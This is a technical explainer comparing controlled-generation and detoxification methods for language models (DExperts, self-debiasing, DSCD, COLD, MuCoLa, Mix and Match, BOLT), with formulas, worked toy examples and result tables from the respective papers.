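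The full comparison also lists toxicity probabilities of 51.8% for PPLM, 21.7% for GeDi and 12.8% for DExperts, but these aren't comparable with the figures above. They match the numbers in Liu and colleagues' DExperts study, where unsteered GPT-2 scored 52.0%. The unsteered model in this table scored 25.4%, so comparing the two sets of figures would make PPLM appear to double toxicity.

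## DExperts: adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

GeDi, FUDGE and NADO all multiply the base model's next-token probabilities by an estimated chance that the text has the attribute. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, instead uses two small language models, an expert tuned on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert tuned on text with the unwanted one. At each step, it adds the expert's logits to the base model's and subtracts the anti-expert's.

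### The rule

All three models process the same text and give every token a logit, written z for the base model, z⁺ for the expert and z⁻ for the anti-expert. The program draws the next token from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the control strength. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule can also take the form

p̃(w | s) ∝ p(w | s) · [p⁺(w | s) / p⁻(w | s)]^α

A product of experts is a distribution made by multiplying several models' probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. DExperts uses one that favors a token if the base model and the expert both assign it a high probability and the anti-expert doesn't.

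In the toy vocabulary, let the expert and anti-expert have the probabilities that GeDi's small model had for the wanted and unwanted classes.

| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| tall | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.083 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

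Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for detoxification. They illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model tuned on toxic comments gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word, although no list of banned words would contain either. The anti-expert learns from whole toxic comments, so it can give a harmless word a high probability because of what usually follows it. The ratio therefore includes some look-ahead, even though the method doesn't predict how the text will end.

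The ratio is least reliable for tokens to which all the models assign low probability. Suppose the base model and the anti-expert both give a stray fragment a probability of one in a million, while the expert gives it one in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000, so at α = 2 the fragment's base-model probability is multiplied by a million. The fragment would then have as much weight as a neutral word with a base-model probability of 1. Fine-tuning had little data to estimate either of the two probabilities in that ratio.

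Before combining the logits, DExperts applies nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 to the base model's distribution and sets the logits of the excluded tokens to minus infinity. It then adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) and samples a token with no further cut. The expert and anti-expert can therefore only reorder tokens that the base model finds plausible. If the cut came after the addition, an implausible token could survive it, because the addition could have made that token one of the most probable. The early cut also limits the steering. If the base model gives a single token 95% of the probability, that token is the only candidate and the experts have no effect at that step.

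### How the rule relates to GeDi's

DExperts and GeDi start from the same two sets of probabilities, so the difference between them comes down to a little algebra. Write r for the ratio q(w | s, a) / q(w | s, ā), which measures how much more likely a token is in the wanted class than in the unwanted one. Write O for the odds of the wanted class before that token:

O = P(a) q(s | a) / [P(ā) q(s | ā)]

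Dividing the top and bottom of the Bayes formula that Krause and colleagues use by the term for the unwanted class gives

p(a | s, w) = O r / (1 + O r)

GeDi multiplies each base probability by this posterior raised to the power ω, while DExperts multiplies it by r^α.

GeDi weights each token by a posterior probability, which never exceeds 1, so it can separate two acceptable tokens only slightly. DExperts uses the likelihood ratio between the expert and the anti-expert, which has no upper limit and can come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the desired and undesired attributes are equally likely beforehand, and two tokens have posteriors of 0.99 and 0.90. At ω = 1, GeDi raises the probability of the first token relative to the second by a factor of 1.1. The likelihood ratios for the same tokens are 99 and 9, so DExperts at α = 1 raises it by a factor of 11.

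The other difference is O, which represents the evidence from all the text so far and appears only in GeDi's formula. The table shows how strongly each method favours "lovely" over "stupid" after three openings. The control strength is 1 throughout, and the small models' probabilities for the two words don't change.

| Odds of the wanted class before the word | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 2.25 | 36 |
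| Even | 9.75 | 36 |
| 1 to 9 | 27 | 36 |

When the text so far looks bad, O is small and the posterior is close to O r. Because O is the same for every candidate, it cancels in rescaling, and GeDi behaves like DExperts with α = ω. When the text looks good, every posterior approaches 1 and GeDi almost stops steering. In DExperts, the earlier text affects steering only through the two models' next-word predictions.

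Bayes' rule supports GeDi's weaker steering here, since a text that is almost certain to end up with the desired attribute needs little correction. But weakening the steering is only safe if the accumulated evidence is right. GeDi's length normalisation also weakens its steering as the text grows. For a neutral text with ω = 30 and a scale of 1, a small change in r has the same effect on GeDi's weights as on DExperts' weights at α = 15/t, where t is the length of the text in tokens. This equivalent α falls from 1.5 at the tenth token to 0.15 at the hundredth, while DExperts keeps α constant.

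Liu and colleagues found that DExperts produced less toxic text than GeDi, and concluded that combining the models' probabilities directly steers better than converting them into class probabilities. But the two systems also differed in their training data and in how they filtered tokens, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of how the probabilities are used.

### What each part contributes to detoxification

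Liu and colleagues trained the toxicity models on public comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition on unintended bias in toxicity classifiers. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it so, counted it as non-toxic if none had, and left out the rest. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments for the anti-expert and 1.4 million non-toxic ones for the expert. Tuning the smallest version of GPT-2 on one graphics card took 18 minutes for the anti-expert and 2 hours 45 minutes for the expert.

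They steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tried the expert and anti-expert in three sizes. They also let the expert write by itself, and they ran a version with only the anti-expert, in which the base model takes the expert's place:

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
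| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert by itself | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, 124 million parameters each | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, 355 million each | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, 774 million each | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

The expert is hardly safer than GPT-2 when it generates text on its own, despite being tuned on 1.4 million clean comments. This tuning apparently removes little of what GPT-2 had already learned. Nearly all the useful information comes from the contrast with the anti-expert, which alone lowers toxicity probability to 0.191.

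Yet leaving out the expert damages the text. Perplexity doubles and Dist-3 falls from 0.85 to 0.73, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a less effective contrast. Suppose the base model gives a formal word like "pursuant" a probability of 0.001, while an anti-expert tuned on internet comments gives it 0.0001. The ratio of base to anti-expert is 10, so at α = 2 the word gains a factor of 100 because commenters seldom use it. An expert tuned on comments from the same source would also give it about 0.0001, and the ratio of expert to anti-expert would be about 1. The expert therefore mainly supplies the anti-expert's style without the insults. It doesn't have to be free of prejudice, and Liu and colleagues think that no language model could be.

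The size of the expert and anti-expert made little difference. Two models of 124 million parameters steered one of 774 million at least as well as larger pairs did, with a slightly lower toxicity probability but a higher perplexity. The smallest pair may have had a stronger steering effect at the same α.

DExperts also worked with little data. In a further test on 1,000 prompts, Liu and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large on samples ranging from about 41,000 to 10 million tokens. Tuning on the smallest sample, which was about 650 comments or less than 0.4% of the toxic set, took about three minutes and reduced toxicity to roughly the level that GeDi reached. Larger samples reduced it further. A website could plausibly collect 650 examples of the language it considers unacceptable.

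DExperts doesn't need the base model's weights, so it can steer a model whose weights are private. Liu and colleagues tried this on Ada, one of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through a paid interface. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so they reweighted only those. This limit makes little difference because DExperts discards unlikely tokens anyway. With the large expert and anti-expert built on GPT-2, DExperts lowered Ada's toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111 and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293. These figures match the results on GPT-2, but Liu and colleagues don't give the perplexity of the steered GPT-3 text.

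They acknowledge that the same technique could generate hateful text automatically.

### Sentiment, where subtraction isn't enough

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on about 5,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,700 negative ones. The same pair can steer toward either sentiment, because reversing the sign of α swaps the expert and the anti-expert. They set α to 3.2 or −3.2. Beyond that, stronger steering made the text much less fluent and had little extra effect on sentiment.

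The prompts came from ordinary web text. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of each, and a sentiment classifier labelled every continuation positive or negative. A prompt counted as negative if all 25 continuations were negative, and as neutral if 12 or 13 were positive. Steering towards positive text from a negative prompt is a hard test because these prompts were chosen so that the unsteered model scores zero.

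| Method, steering towards positive | Positive, from negative prompts | Positive, from neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.0% | 50.0% | 29.3 |
| DExperts, 774 million each | 36.4% | 94.5% | 45.8 |
| DExperts, 124 million each | 31.6% | 94.6% | 42.1 |
| GeDi | 26.8% | 86.0% | 58.4 |
| Positive expert by itself | 43.8% | 79.8% | 64.3 |
| Anti-expert only | 4.4% | 60.7% | 46.0 |

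The classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the DExperts models, while GeDi's guide was trained on a different one, which could have favoured DExperts. But when Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi's guide on the DExperts collection, its results became one or two points worse, so the choice of reviews doesn't explain the gap.

When the positive expert wrote the text by itself, it did best on negative prompts but had the highest perplexity in the table, because it tended to turn every text towards films. GeDi's small model also turned towards films when it wrote by itself. In the full DExperts and GeDi methods, the film vocabulary mostly cancels out.

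Subtracting a negative anti-expert turned only 4.4% of the hard cases positive, although the same approach had worked fairly well against toxicity. Any text without abuse counts as non-toxic, so moving away from toxic text in any direction succeeds. Moving away from a bad review, however, may lead to a neutral statement or a change of subject, and nothing in the formula raises the probability of praise. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that steering away from negative sentiment gives too little guidance towards positive sentiment. They also used a weaker setting here, α = 2 instead of 3.2, which must account for part of the shortfall.

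Steering from positive to negative was somewhat easier than the reverse. With DExperts, 64.0% of the continuations of positive prompts were negative, while 36.4% of the continuations of negative prompts were positive. Human judges preferred its negative continuations to those of plain GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and a further-trained GPT-2 in 62–78% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that positive openings are easier to reverse than negative ones, but that readers may find the sudden change strange.

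As a proof of concept, Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting complete sentences, using the sentiment expert and anti-expert to steer BART, the base model. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". A complaint about good food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant". Both rewrites changed the sentiment, but the second also lost most of the content, since the two small steering models receive only the words generated so far and not the original sentence.

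### Getting the contrast from a prompt

An anti-expert has to give unwanted text a higher probability than the base model does, and a suitable prompt may be enough to achieve this. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, first tested whether pretrained models could recognise such text. They showed each model a sentence and a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Averaged over six attributes, GPT-2 XL agreed with Perspective API on 72.7% of sentences, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 on 87.3%. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. These figures would probably have been lower if the test had included borderline cases, but it used only the sentences that Perspective had scored highest and lowest.

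To steer, the program runs the model twice at each step, once on the plain prompt x and once with a sentence in front of it such as "The following text contains a threat:". Write x⁻ for the second version. For each token the program computes

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x⁻)

Δ is negative for words that the added sentence makes more likely. The program multiplies the probability of each of these words by e^(λΔ) or 0.01, whichever is larger, where λ is the control strength. It leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

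If the added sentence changes the toy probabilities to 0.3 for "lovely", 0.2 for "tall" and 0.5 for "stupid", only "stupid" has a negative Δ (−0.3). At λ = 10, its multiplier is e^−3, or about 0.05, and the steered probabilities are 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. "Lovely" and "tall" keep their ratio of 5 to 3, whereas DExperts would favour one over the other.

Because the method uses a difference instead of a ratio, it penalizes rare words only lightly. If the added sentence raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, Δ is −0.009, and at λ = 10 the word loses 9% of its weight. DExperts at α = 1 would divide that weight by ten. The difference also approaches zero when the base model already gives a word a probability near 1, because the added sentence can't raise it much further. This may explain one failure that Schick and colleagues show. Their prompt broke off in the middle of a quoted insult,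 and at λ = 10 the steered model continued it with the same death threat three times, exactly as plain GPT-2 XL had.

Schick and colleagues give two reasons for not asking the model directly for harmless text. Language models of the time handled negation badly. Also, a text introduced with the words "The following text is not racist" is very likely to have something to do with race, so the instruction would change the probability of every word and pull the model towards the subject.

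They tested the method on 1,225 of the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, generating one continuation for each. The share of toxic continuations fell from 61.1% to 45.7% at λ = 10 and to 29.5% at λ = 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at λ = 10 and to 21.4 at λ = 100. Banning a list of 403 words lowered the toxic share to 44.5%, about the same as steering at λ = 10, and combining the two lowered it to 36.5%. Crowdworkers who judged continuations of 100 prompts found 19.7% toxic with steering at λ = 100, compared with 39.0% without it. They also rated the steered text slightly more fluent, despite its higher perplexity.

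A user can describe a new unwanted attribute in a sentence, with no training data, but each attribute requires another pass through the full-sized model for every token. The method is also sensitive to wording. In the recognition test, deleting the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced the accuracy of almost every model. On a test of social stereotypes, steering reduced the overall bias of three other models by between 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points but increased bias related to sexual orientation in all three. Schick and colleagues point out that some of the sentence pairs in that category insult both groups, so the method has no inoffensive sentence to favor.

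### Training the toxic model on the base model's own output

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) also used a tuned anti-expert, but trained it on generated text instead of a corpus of toxic comments. They gave GPT-2 Large 5,000 highly toxic prompts, collected 130,000 of its continuations and tuned the smallest GPT-2 on them. The method still relied on outside labels, because the researchers chose the prompts by their Perspective scores.

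Their formula combines the two models' logits as αu − v, where u comes from the base model, v comes from the toxic one, and α is the weight of the base model. They set α to zero throughout to get the greatest control over toxicity. The base model is then used only to select the k most likely tokens, and each of these tokens has a chance inversely proportional to its probability under the toxic model. With the toy numbers, "lovely" and "tall" would each have a probability of 0.43 and "stupid" 0.14, although the base model gives "lovely" a higher probability than "tall".

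Because this rule ignores the base model's preferences at every step, it can promote a token that is unlikely in toxic text only because it is ungrammatical at that point. With k = 10, average toxicity on story prompts fell from 0.216 to 0.140, and diversity rose from 54 to 83 on a scale of 100. Xu and colleagues treat the higher diversity as a sign of quality, but choosing unlikely words also raises diversity, and they report neither perplexity nor human ratings for the steered text. One of their chosen examples contains the awkward phrase "deciding in such a way I should hit you".

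On toxic prompts, the average fell from 0.492 to 0.261. The same prompts had been used to generate the toxic model's training text, so the story prompts are the fairer test.

### Contrasting the layers of one model

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, take the contrast from inside a single model and tune nothing. A transformer turns only its last layer's vectors into logits, but a program can apply the same final step to any earlier layer and read off a next-token distribution there. DSCD compares four such distributions:

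- The output layer gives the model's usual prediction.
- The toxic layer is the one where the vectors for a safe and an unsafe answer lie furthest apart.
- The safety layer is the one whose distribution differs most from the toxic layer's.
- The hallucination layer is the one whose distribution differs most from the output layer's.

The program computes an unwanted distribution by taking the hallucination layer's distribution, subtracting the safety layer's and adding the toxic layer's. It then subtracts the logarithm of the result from the logarithm of the output layer's distribution, considering only tokens that are reasonably likely under the output layer. As written, the formula can produce negative probabilities, which have no logarithm. If the terms are log-probabilities instead, it becomes the DExperts rule with the safety layer as expert and the toxic and hallucination layers as two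 anti-experts.

Finding the toxic layer requires a safe and an unsafe answer to every request, so a faster version chooses the layer in advance. In all three models that Dong and colleagues list, this layer is at or near the end, for example layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2. Its late position may have little to do with toxicity, because vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer, and the distance between them grows too.

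By 2025 the test had changed from web sentences that a model might continue offensively to requests designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. On such requests, DSCD raised the average share of safe answers from 57.5% to 65.9% for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and from 43.3% to 51.3% for Mistral. An earlier method that edits the weights of the toxic layer reached 95.2% on Llama 2, and adding DSCD brought it to 98.8%. DSCD lowered the fluency score in this test for all four models, from 7.33 to 6.87 for Llama 2, although Dong and colleagues claim state-of-the-art fluency. Contrasting layers takes little computation and helps somewhat, but much less than changing the weights.

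### Rewriting the training data instead

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, returned to a tuned anti-expert but used it earlier, to prepare training data. They prompted a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite toxic texts without the abuse, steered it away from a half-billion-parameter toxic model as it wrote, and then trained other models on the results. The trained models need no steering when they generate text, but the training changes their base weights.

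Their rule, soft contrastive decoding, sets its own strength at each step. The program measures the distance δ between the two models' next-token distributions and computes

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

It then subtracts α|z⁻| from the logits of only those tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly over the base model, up to a share α of the vocabulary. A distance of 0.1 gives an α of about 0.09, so at least 91% of the vocabulary would keep its original logits. Shao and colleagues wanted to avoid the incoherent rewrites that ordinary contrastive decoding tended to produce. But the size of the penalty is hard to justify, because adding the same number to all of a model's logits changes |z⁻| without changing the model's probabilities. Two toxic models with identical predictions could therefore impose different penalties. DExperts avoids this problem because the softmax cancels such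 a shift.

Training GPT-2 XL on the rewritten texts lowered its toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18 on prompts about the groups that the texts covered. (The abstract gives the starting value as 0.42, but the results list that value for two competing methods.) The pipeline also samples several rewrites and picks one partly by its score from Detoxify, the classifier used for the final evaluation. In an ablation with one sample and no such selection, the toxicity probability was still only 0.26, compared with 0.48 for the rewriting prompt alone, so most of the gain comes from the contrast. The trained model became more repetitive, with Dist-3 falling from 0.46 to 0.22.

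Shao and colleagues also ran DExperts on four models, using prompts with open or implied hostility towards social groups.

| Base model | Toxicity probability, unsteered | With DExperts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The reductions range from about a tenth to a half, whereas Liu and colleagues cut the probability of toxicity on GPT-2 Large by three quarters. A competitor's settings may explain part of the difference, and the two tests used different classifiers. The prompts probably matter too, because Liu and colleagues used harmless prompts and tuned their anti-expert on comments that at least half of the annotators had labelled toxic. Such an anti-expert is unlikely to give extra probability to the politely worded prejudice that many of the newer prompts tend to elicit.

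## Energy functions and Langevin sampling over whole sequences

DExperts and the other methods that adjust next-token probabilities write from left to right and never revise a word. If they misjudge how the text will end, they have to continue from the mistake. They also have no direct way to write towards a fixed ending. In "The ____ has eight legs", the words after the gap determine the missing word, but GPT-2 predicts it from "The" alone. Exact values of p(a | s, w) would solve both problems, because a program that had them would never choose a word it later needed to change. Nobody can compute these values for a large model, so several groups drafted the whole text first and then revised it.

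### Energy and the Langevin step

An energy function gives a complete text y a single number, with lower numbers for better texts. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, define it as a weighted sum:

E(y) = −Σ λᵢ fᵢ(y)

Each fᵢ scores one requirement, such as fluency or the presence of a keyword, and λᵢ is its weight. The energy defines a distribution over texts,

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

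where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the two terms are the base model's log-probability and the attribute model's log p(a|y), each with a weight of 1, this is Bayes' rule again. But a term can also be a score that isn't a probability at all.

Z is another sum with too many terms to compute, but comparing two texts doesn't require it, since a text with an energy of 3 is always e², or about 7.4, times as probable as one with an energy of 5. Langevin dynamics avoids Z too, because it uses only the gradient of the energy:

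y ← y − η ∇E(y) + noise

Here η is the step size. Suppose y is a single number with energy (y − 2)²/2, which is lowest at 2 and has gradient y − 2. If y starts at 0 and η is 0.5, the gradient is −2, so the first step moves y to 1 plus noise. If that noise is 0.2, the next step moves y from 1.2 to 1.6 plus new noise. The noise keeps y from settling at 2, and the values y visits approximately follow p(y), a bell curve centered at 2 with a variance of 1.

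The noise needs a variance of 2η for this to work, and even then large steps cause error. In this example, the visited values have a variance of 1.33 at η = 0.5 and 1.05 at η = 0.1. Smaller steps are more accurate but take longer to explore the distribution.

### COLD, step by step

Gradients can't be taken with respect to discrete tokens, so COLD works on a soft sequence, which has a vector of logits over the whole vocabulary at each position. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a ten-token sequence has about 500,000 logits. Applying softmax to each vector gives the probabilities for a soft token like PPLM's. COLD uses gradients to revise the entire draft, whereas PPLM used them to adjust its activations before each new token.

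1. The base model, GPT-2 XL, writes a draft by greedy decoding, and the program keeps its logits as the starting soft sequence.
2. The program computes the energy of the soft sequence and its gradient with respect to every logit.
3. It takes a Langevin step of size 0.1.
4. It repeats the second and third steps 2,000 times, lowering the noise level from 1 to 0.01 along the way.
5. It converts the soft sequence into words.

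The fluency term compares the probabilities at each position, written s(v), with the base model's prediction from the soft tokens before it:

f = Σ p(v | earlier soft tokens) log s(v)

The sum runs over every word v at every position. If the base model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three toy words, a soft token with the same probabilities scores −1.03, while one with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores −1.55. The term therefore penalises a draft for concentrating its probability on one word, even the most likely one, whereas an ordinary log-probability would reward that choice.

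The context term is the log-probability that the base model assigns to the fixed text on the right when it follows the draft. The keyword term is a smooth version of BLEU. It rewards the keywords when applied to single words, and it can also keep the draft close to a reference text when applied to phrases. Qin and colleagues also used a second fluency term from a model trained to predict text from right to left.

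To convert the result into words, the program chooses a token for each position in order. It considers the base model's k most likely tokens given the words already chosen, and takes the one with the highest logit in the soft sequence. With k = 2 in the toy vocabulary, the candidates would be "lovely" and "tall", so the program couldn't choose "stupid" however high its logit. For some tasks, the keywords are always candidates too. Qin and colleagues set k to 2 or 5, which leaves the base model a lot of control. Raising k from 2 to 100 lowered raters' grammar scores from 4.38 to 3.80 out of 5 and didn't improve coherence.

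The noise schedule makes COLD more a search method than a sampler. A step size of 0.1 requires noise with a variance of 0.2, but in the last 500 steps the variance is at most 0.01. Qin and colleagues describe the schedule as a move from exploration to optimisation.

### Gaps, rewrites and keywords

In the first of its three tests, COLD had to write a sentence joining the beginning and end of a story. One story begins with the purchase of red shoes and ends with the narrator getting a white pair with no heels. COLD wrote "I was going to buy heels but they were out of stock." Crowdworkers rated 200 such sentences from 1 to 5. The methods compared included DeLorean, an earlier gradient method from the same lead author.

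| Method | Grammar | Fits the beginning | Fits the ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, given only the beginning | 4.57 | 3.95 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| DeLorean | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| COLD | 4.44 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.96 |

COLD fitted the ending best, but the gains are modest, and its average score of 2.96 is slightly below the middle of the scale. COLD also drew 16 samples for each story and kept one with low perplexity. In a separate ablation, removing any one of the keyword, context or right-to-left fluency terms improved grammar but reduced overall coherence. Without the keyword term, grammar rose from 4.17 to 4.54 and coherence fell from 2.83 to 2.69.

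In the second test, the beginning of a story changed and the program had to adapt the ending with as few edits as possible. Raters gave COLD 1.82 out of 3 for preserving the ending and 2.12 for coherence, compared with 1.81 and 1.92 for DeLorean. GPT-2 XL, which simply continued the new beginning, scored 1.21 and 2.30.

The third test, using CommonGen, required a sentence containing a given set of words. COLD did this without the training that NADO needs for each base model. It included 94.5% of the words, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a form of beam search designed for this task. COLD's sentences had higher perplexity (55.0 against 28.6), and raters found them less fluent (2.07 against 2.53 out of 3). For the words "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", it produced "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients." The size of COLD's lead in coverage is uncertain because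 Qin and colleagues also report that NeuroLogic included 3.30 of the given words on average, which would be about 73% of the usual four or five, not 91%.

None of these tests involved toxicity or sentiment. COLD took 33.6 seconds per sample with GPT-2 XL and 22.7 seconds with the 355-million-parameter GPT-2.

### MuCoLa: attributes as limits

MuCoLa grew out of MuCoCO, which *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) introduced for tasks such as making a translation more formal while keeping its meaning, with up to six constraints at a time. MuCoCO represented each position by probabilities over the whole vocabulary, starting with all words equally likely, and took 100 gradient steps without noise. It had to fix the output length in advance, so it ran the procedure for 11 lengths and kept the best result.

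MuCoLa, the method introduced in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022), adds noise to draw varied samples and searches over word embeddings instead of vocabulary-sized vectors. For GPT-2 Large, this reduces a 20-token draft from about a million numbers to 25,600. In the paper's memory tests, the version with vocabulary-sized vectors failed beyond 20 tokens even on the largest graphics card, while MuCoLa could handle up to 500.

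MuCoLa starts from random words and takes up to 250 Langevin steps. After each step, it replaces every vector with the nearest embedding of a real word. In early trials without this projection, most low-energy results were garbled text.

The energy also works differently. In a weighted sum, the attribute term keeps pushing however good the text already is, and its weight is hard to choose. Kumar and colleagues instead set a limit εᵢ for each constraint function fᵢ, such as a toxicity score below 0.01, and use

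E(y) = −log p(y) + Σ λᵢ (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ)

Here lower values of fᵢ are better, and the program adjusts the weights as it goes:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + κ (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ))

Suppose the toxicity limit is 0.1, the draft scores 0.4 and κ is 1. The weight grows by 0.3 at every step, which strengthens the push against toxicity. If the score falls to 0.05, the weight shrinks by 0.05 per step until it reaches zero, leaving only the base model's preference. The target distribution is the same as NADO's.

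Kumar and colleagues tested this on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts study.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 0.371 | 12.97 | 0.82 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 | 0.83 |

MuCoLa roughly matched DExperts on toxicity and stayed closer to GPT-2's perplexity. However, the DExperts results in this comparison come from the version with the smallest expert and anti-expert. With the largest pair, DExperts had a perplexity of 32.41, which makes MuCoLa's advantage much smaller. Human judges found the two methods equal in toxicity and fluency, but found MuCoLa's texts more relevant to the prompt.

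For positive sentiment, MuCoLa worked best with two classifiers, one trained on film reviews and the other on Yelp reviews. A third classifier classified 96.0% of MuCoLa's 20-token texts as positive, compared with 95.4% for DExperts and 61.3% for plain GPT-2. MuCoLa's perplexity was 28.9, against 55.4 for DExperts, but its Dist-3 was 0.74, lower than GPT-2's 0.88. Many of its 50-token texts ended in repetition. MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time when it had to produce a positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse.

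On CommonGen, MuCoLa covered 99.7% of the required words. Raters scored its fluency at 2.29 out of 3, higher than COLD's but lower than NeuroLogic's. Kumar and colleagues estimate that MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary left-to-right generation.

### Mix and Match: proposals without gradients

COLD and MuCoLa need gradients from every model in the energy, and MuCoLa's models must also share one set of embeddings. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) needs only a score for each complete text. Its base model is BERT, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

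At each step, the program hides one word, and BERT proposes a replacement. The program accepts the new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability

min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · q(old word) / q(new word))

where q is BERT's probability for the word in that position. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Suppose a review says "awful" and BERT gives "awful" a probability of 0.1 and "wonderful" 0.2. If the energy falls from 10 to 9 with "wonderful", the formula gives e × 0.1/0.2, or 1.36, so the program always accepts the change. It accepts the reverse change with a probability of 0.74. BERT proposes "wonderful" twice as often, and the acceptance rule corrects for this. In the long run, the program spends e times as long on the "wonderful" version, exactly as the energies require.

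The energy combines BERT's score for the text with a score from an attribute classifier. For rewriting, it also includes a penalty for each word that differs from the original. One rewrite turned "it is a cool place, with lots to see and try" into "it is a stupid place, with nothing to see and try". On 1,000 Yelp sentences, the more cautious setting changed 1.83 words on average, and a separate classifier labeled 82.9% of the results with the requested sentiment. Every step replaces one word with another, so the method can't change the length of a text.

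Mireshghallah and colleagues also compared it with PPLM on new text in a requested sentiment.

| Length in tokens | Right sentiment, Mix and Match | Right sentiment, PPLM | Raters who found Mix and Match more fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 65.1% | 58.0% | 71.1% |
| 20 | 65.9% | 57.6% | 62.9% |
| 50 | 68.6% | 60.7% | 46.7% |

The classifier used in the energy function labelled about 95% of the Mix and Match texts as correct, but the separate classifier in the table put the figure at 65–69%. Much of the apparent success was therefore specific to the classifier that the program was optimising. Perplexity also conflicted with human opinion. PPLM's texts had much lower perplexity under GPT-2 XL at every length, while BERT's own score was better for Mix and Match.

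Generating a 20-token text took 8 seconds, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE. The program visits every position 8 to 15 times, so it makes 160 to 300 proposals for 20 tokens, and scoring each one with BERT means masking every token in turn.

### An outside comparison of speed

In *BOLT*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) compared all three methods with their own on the same sentiment task. BOLT keeps left-to-right generation but adds an adjustable bias to the logits at each position. It generates a complete text, computes the energy, uses the gradient to adjust all the biases, and repeats until the text meets the constraint. Because the base model predicts every token from the actual words before it, BOLT needs far fewer rounds to produce readable text.

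| Method | Right sentiment, separate classifier | Right sentiment, human judges | Judged most fluent | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 55.1% | not tested | not tested | 9.09 | 2.04 |
| MuCoLa | 86.6% | 65.0% | 10.0% | 11.36 | 0.80 |
| Mix and Match | 85.0% | 33.9% | 15.6% | 66.75 | 1.62 |
| BOLT | 80.1% | 56.7% | 74.4% | 8.12 | 13.79 |

At these speeds, a 20-token text takes about 10 seconds with COLD, 12 with Mix and Match, 25 with MuCoLa and 1.5 with BOLT. COLD hardly controlled sentiment, since its accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. MuCoLa had the strongest control, but one of its samples gets stuck repeating a word, describing a chicken as "a perfect, and very, very, very, very".

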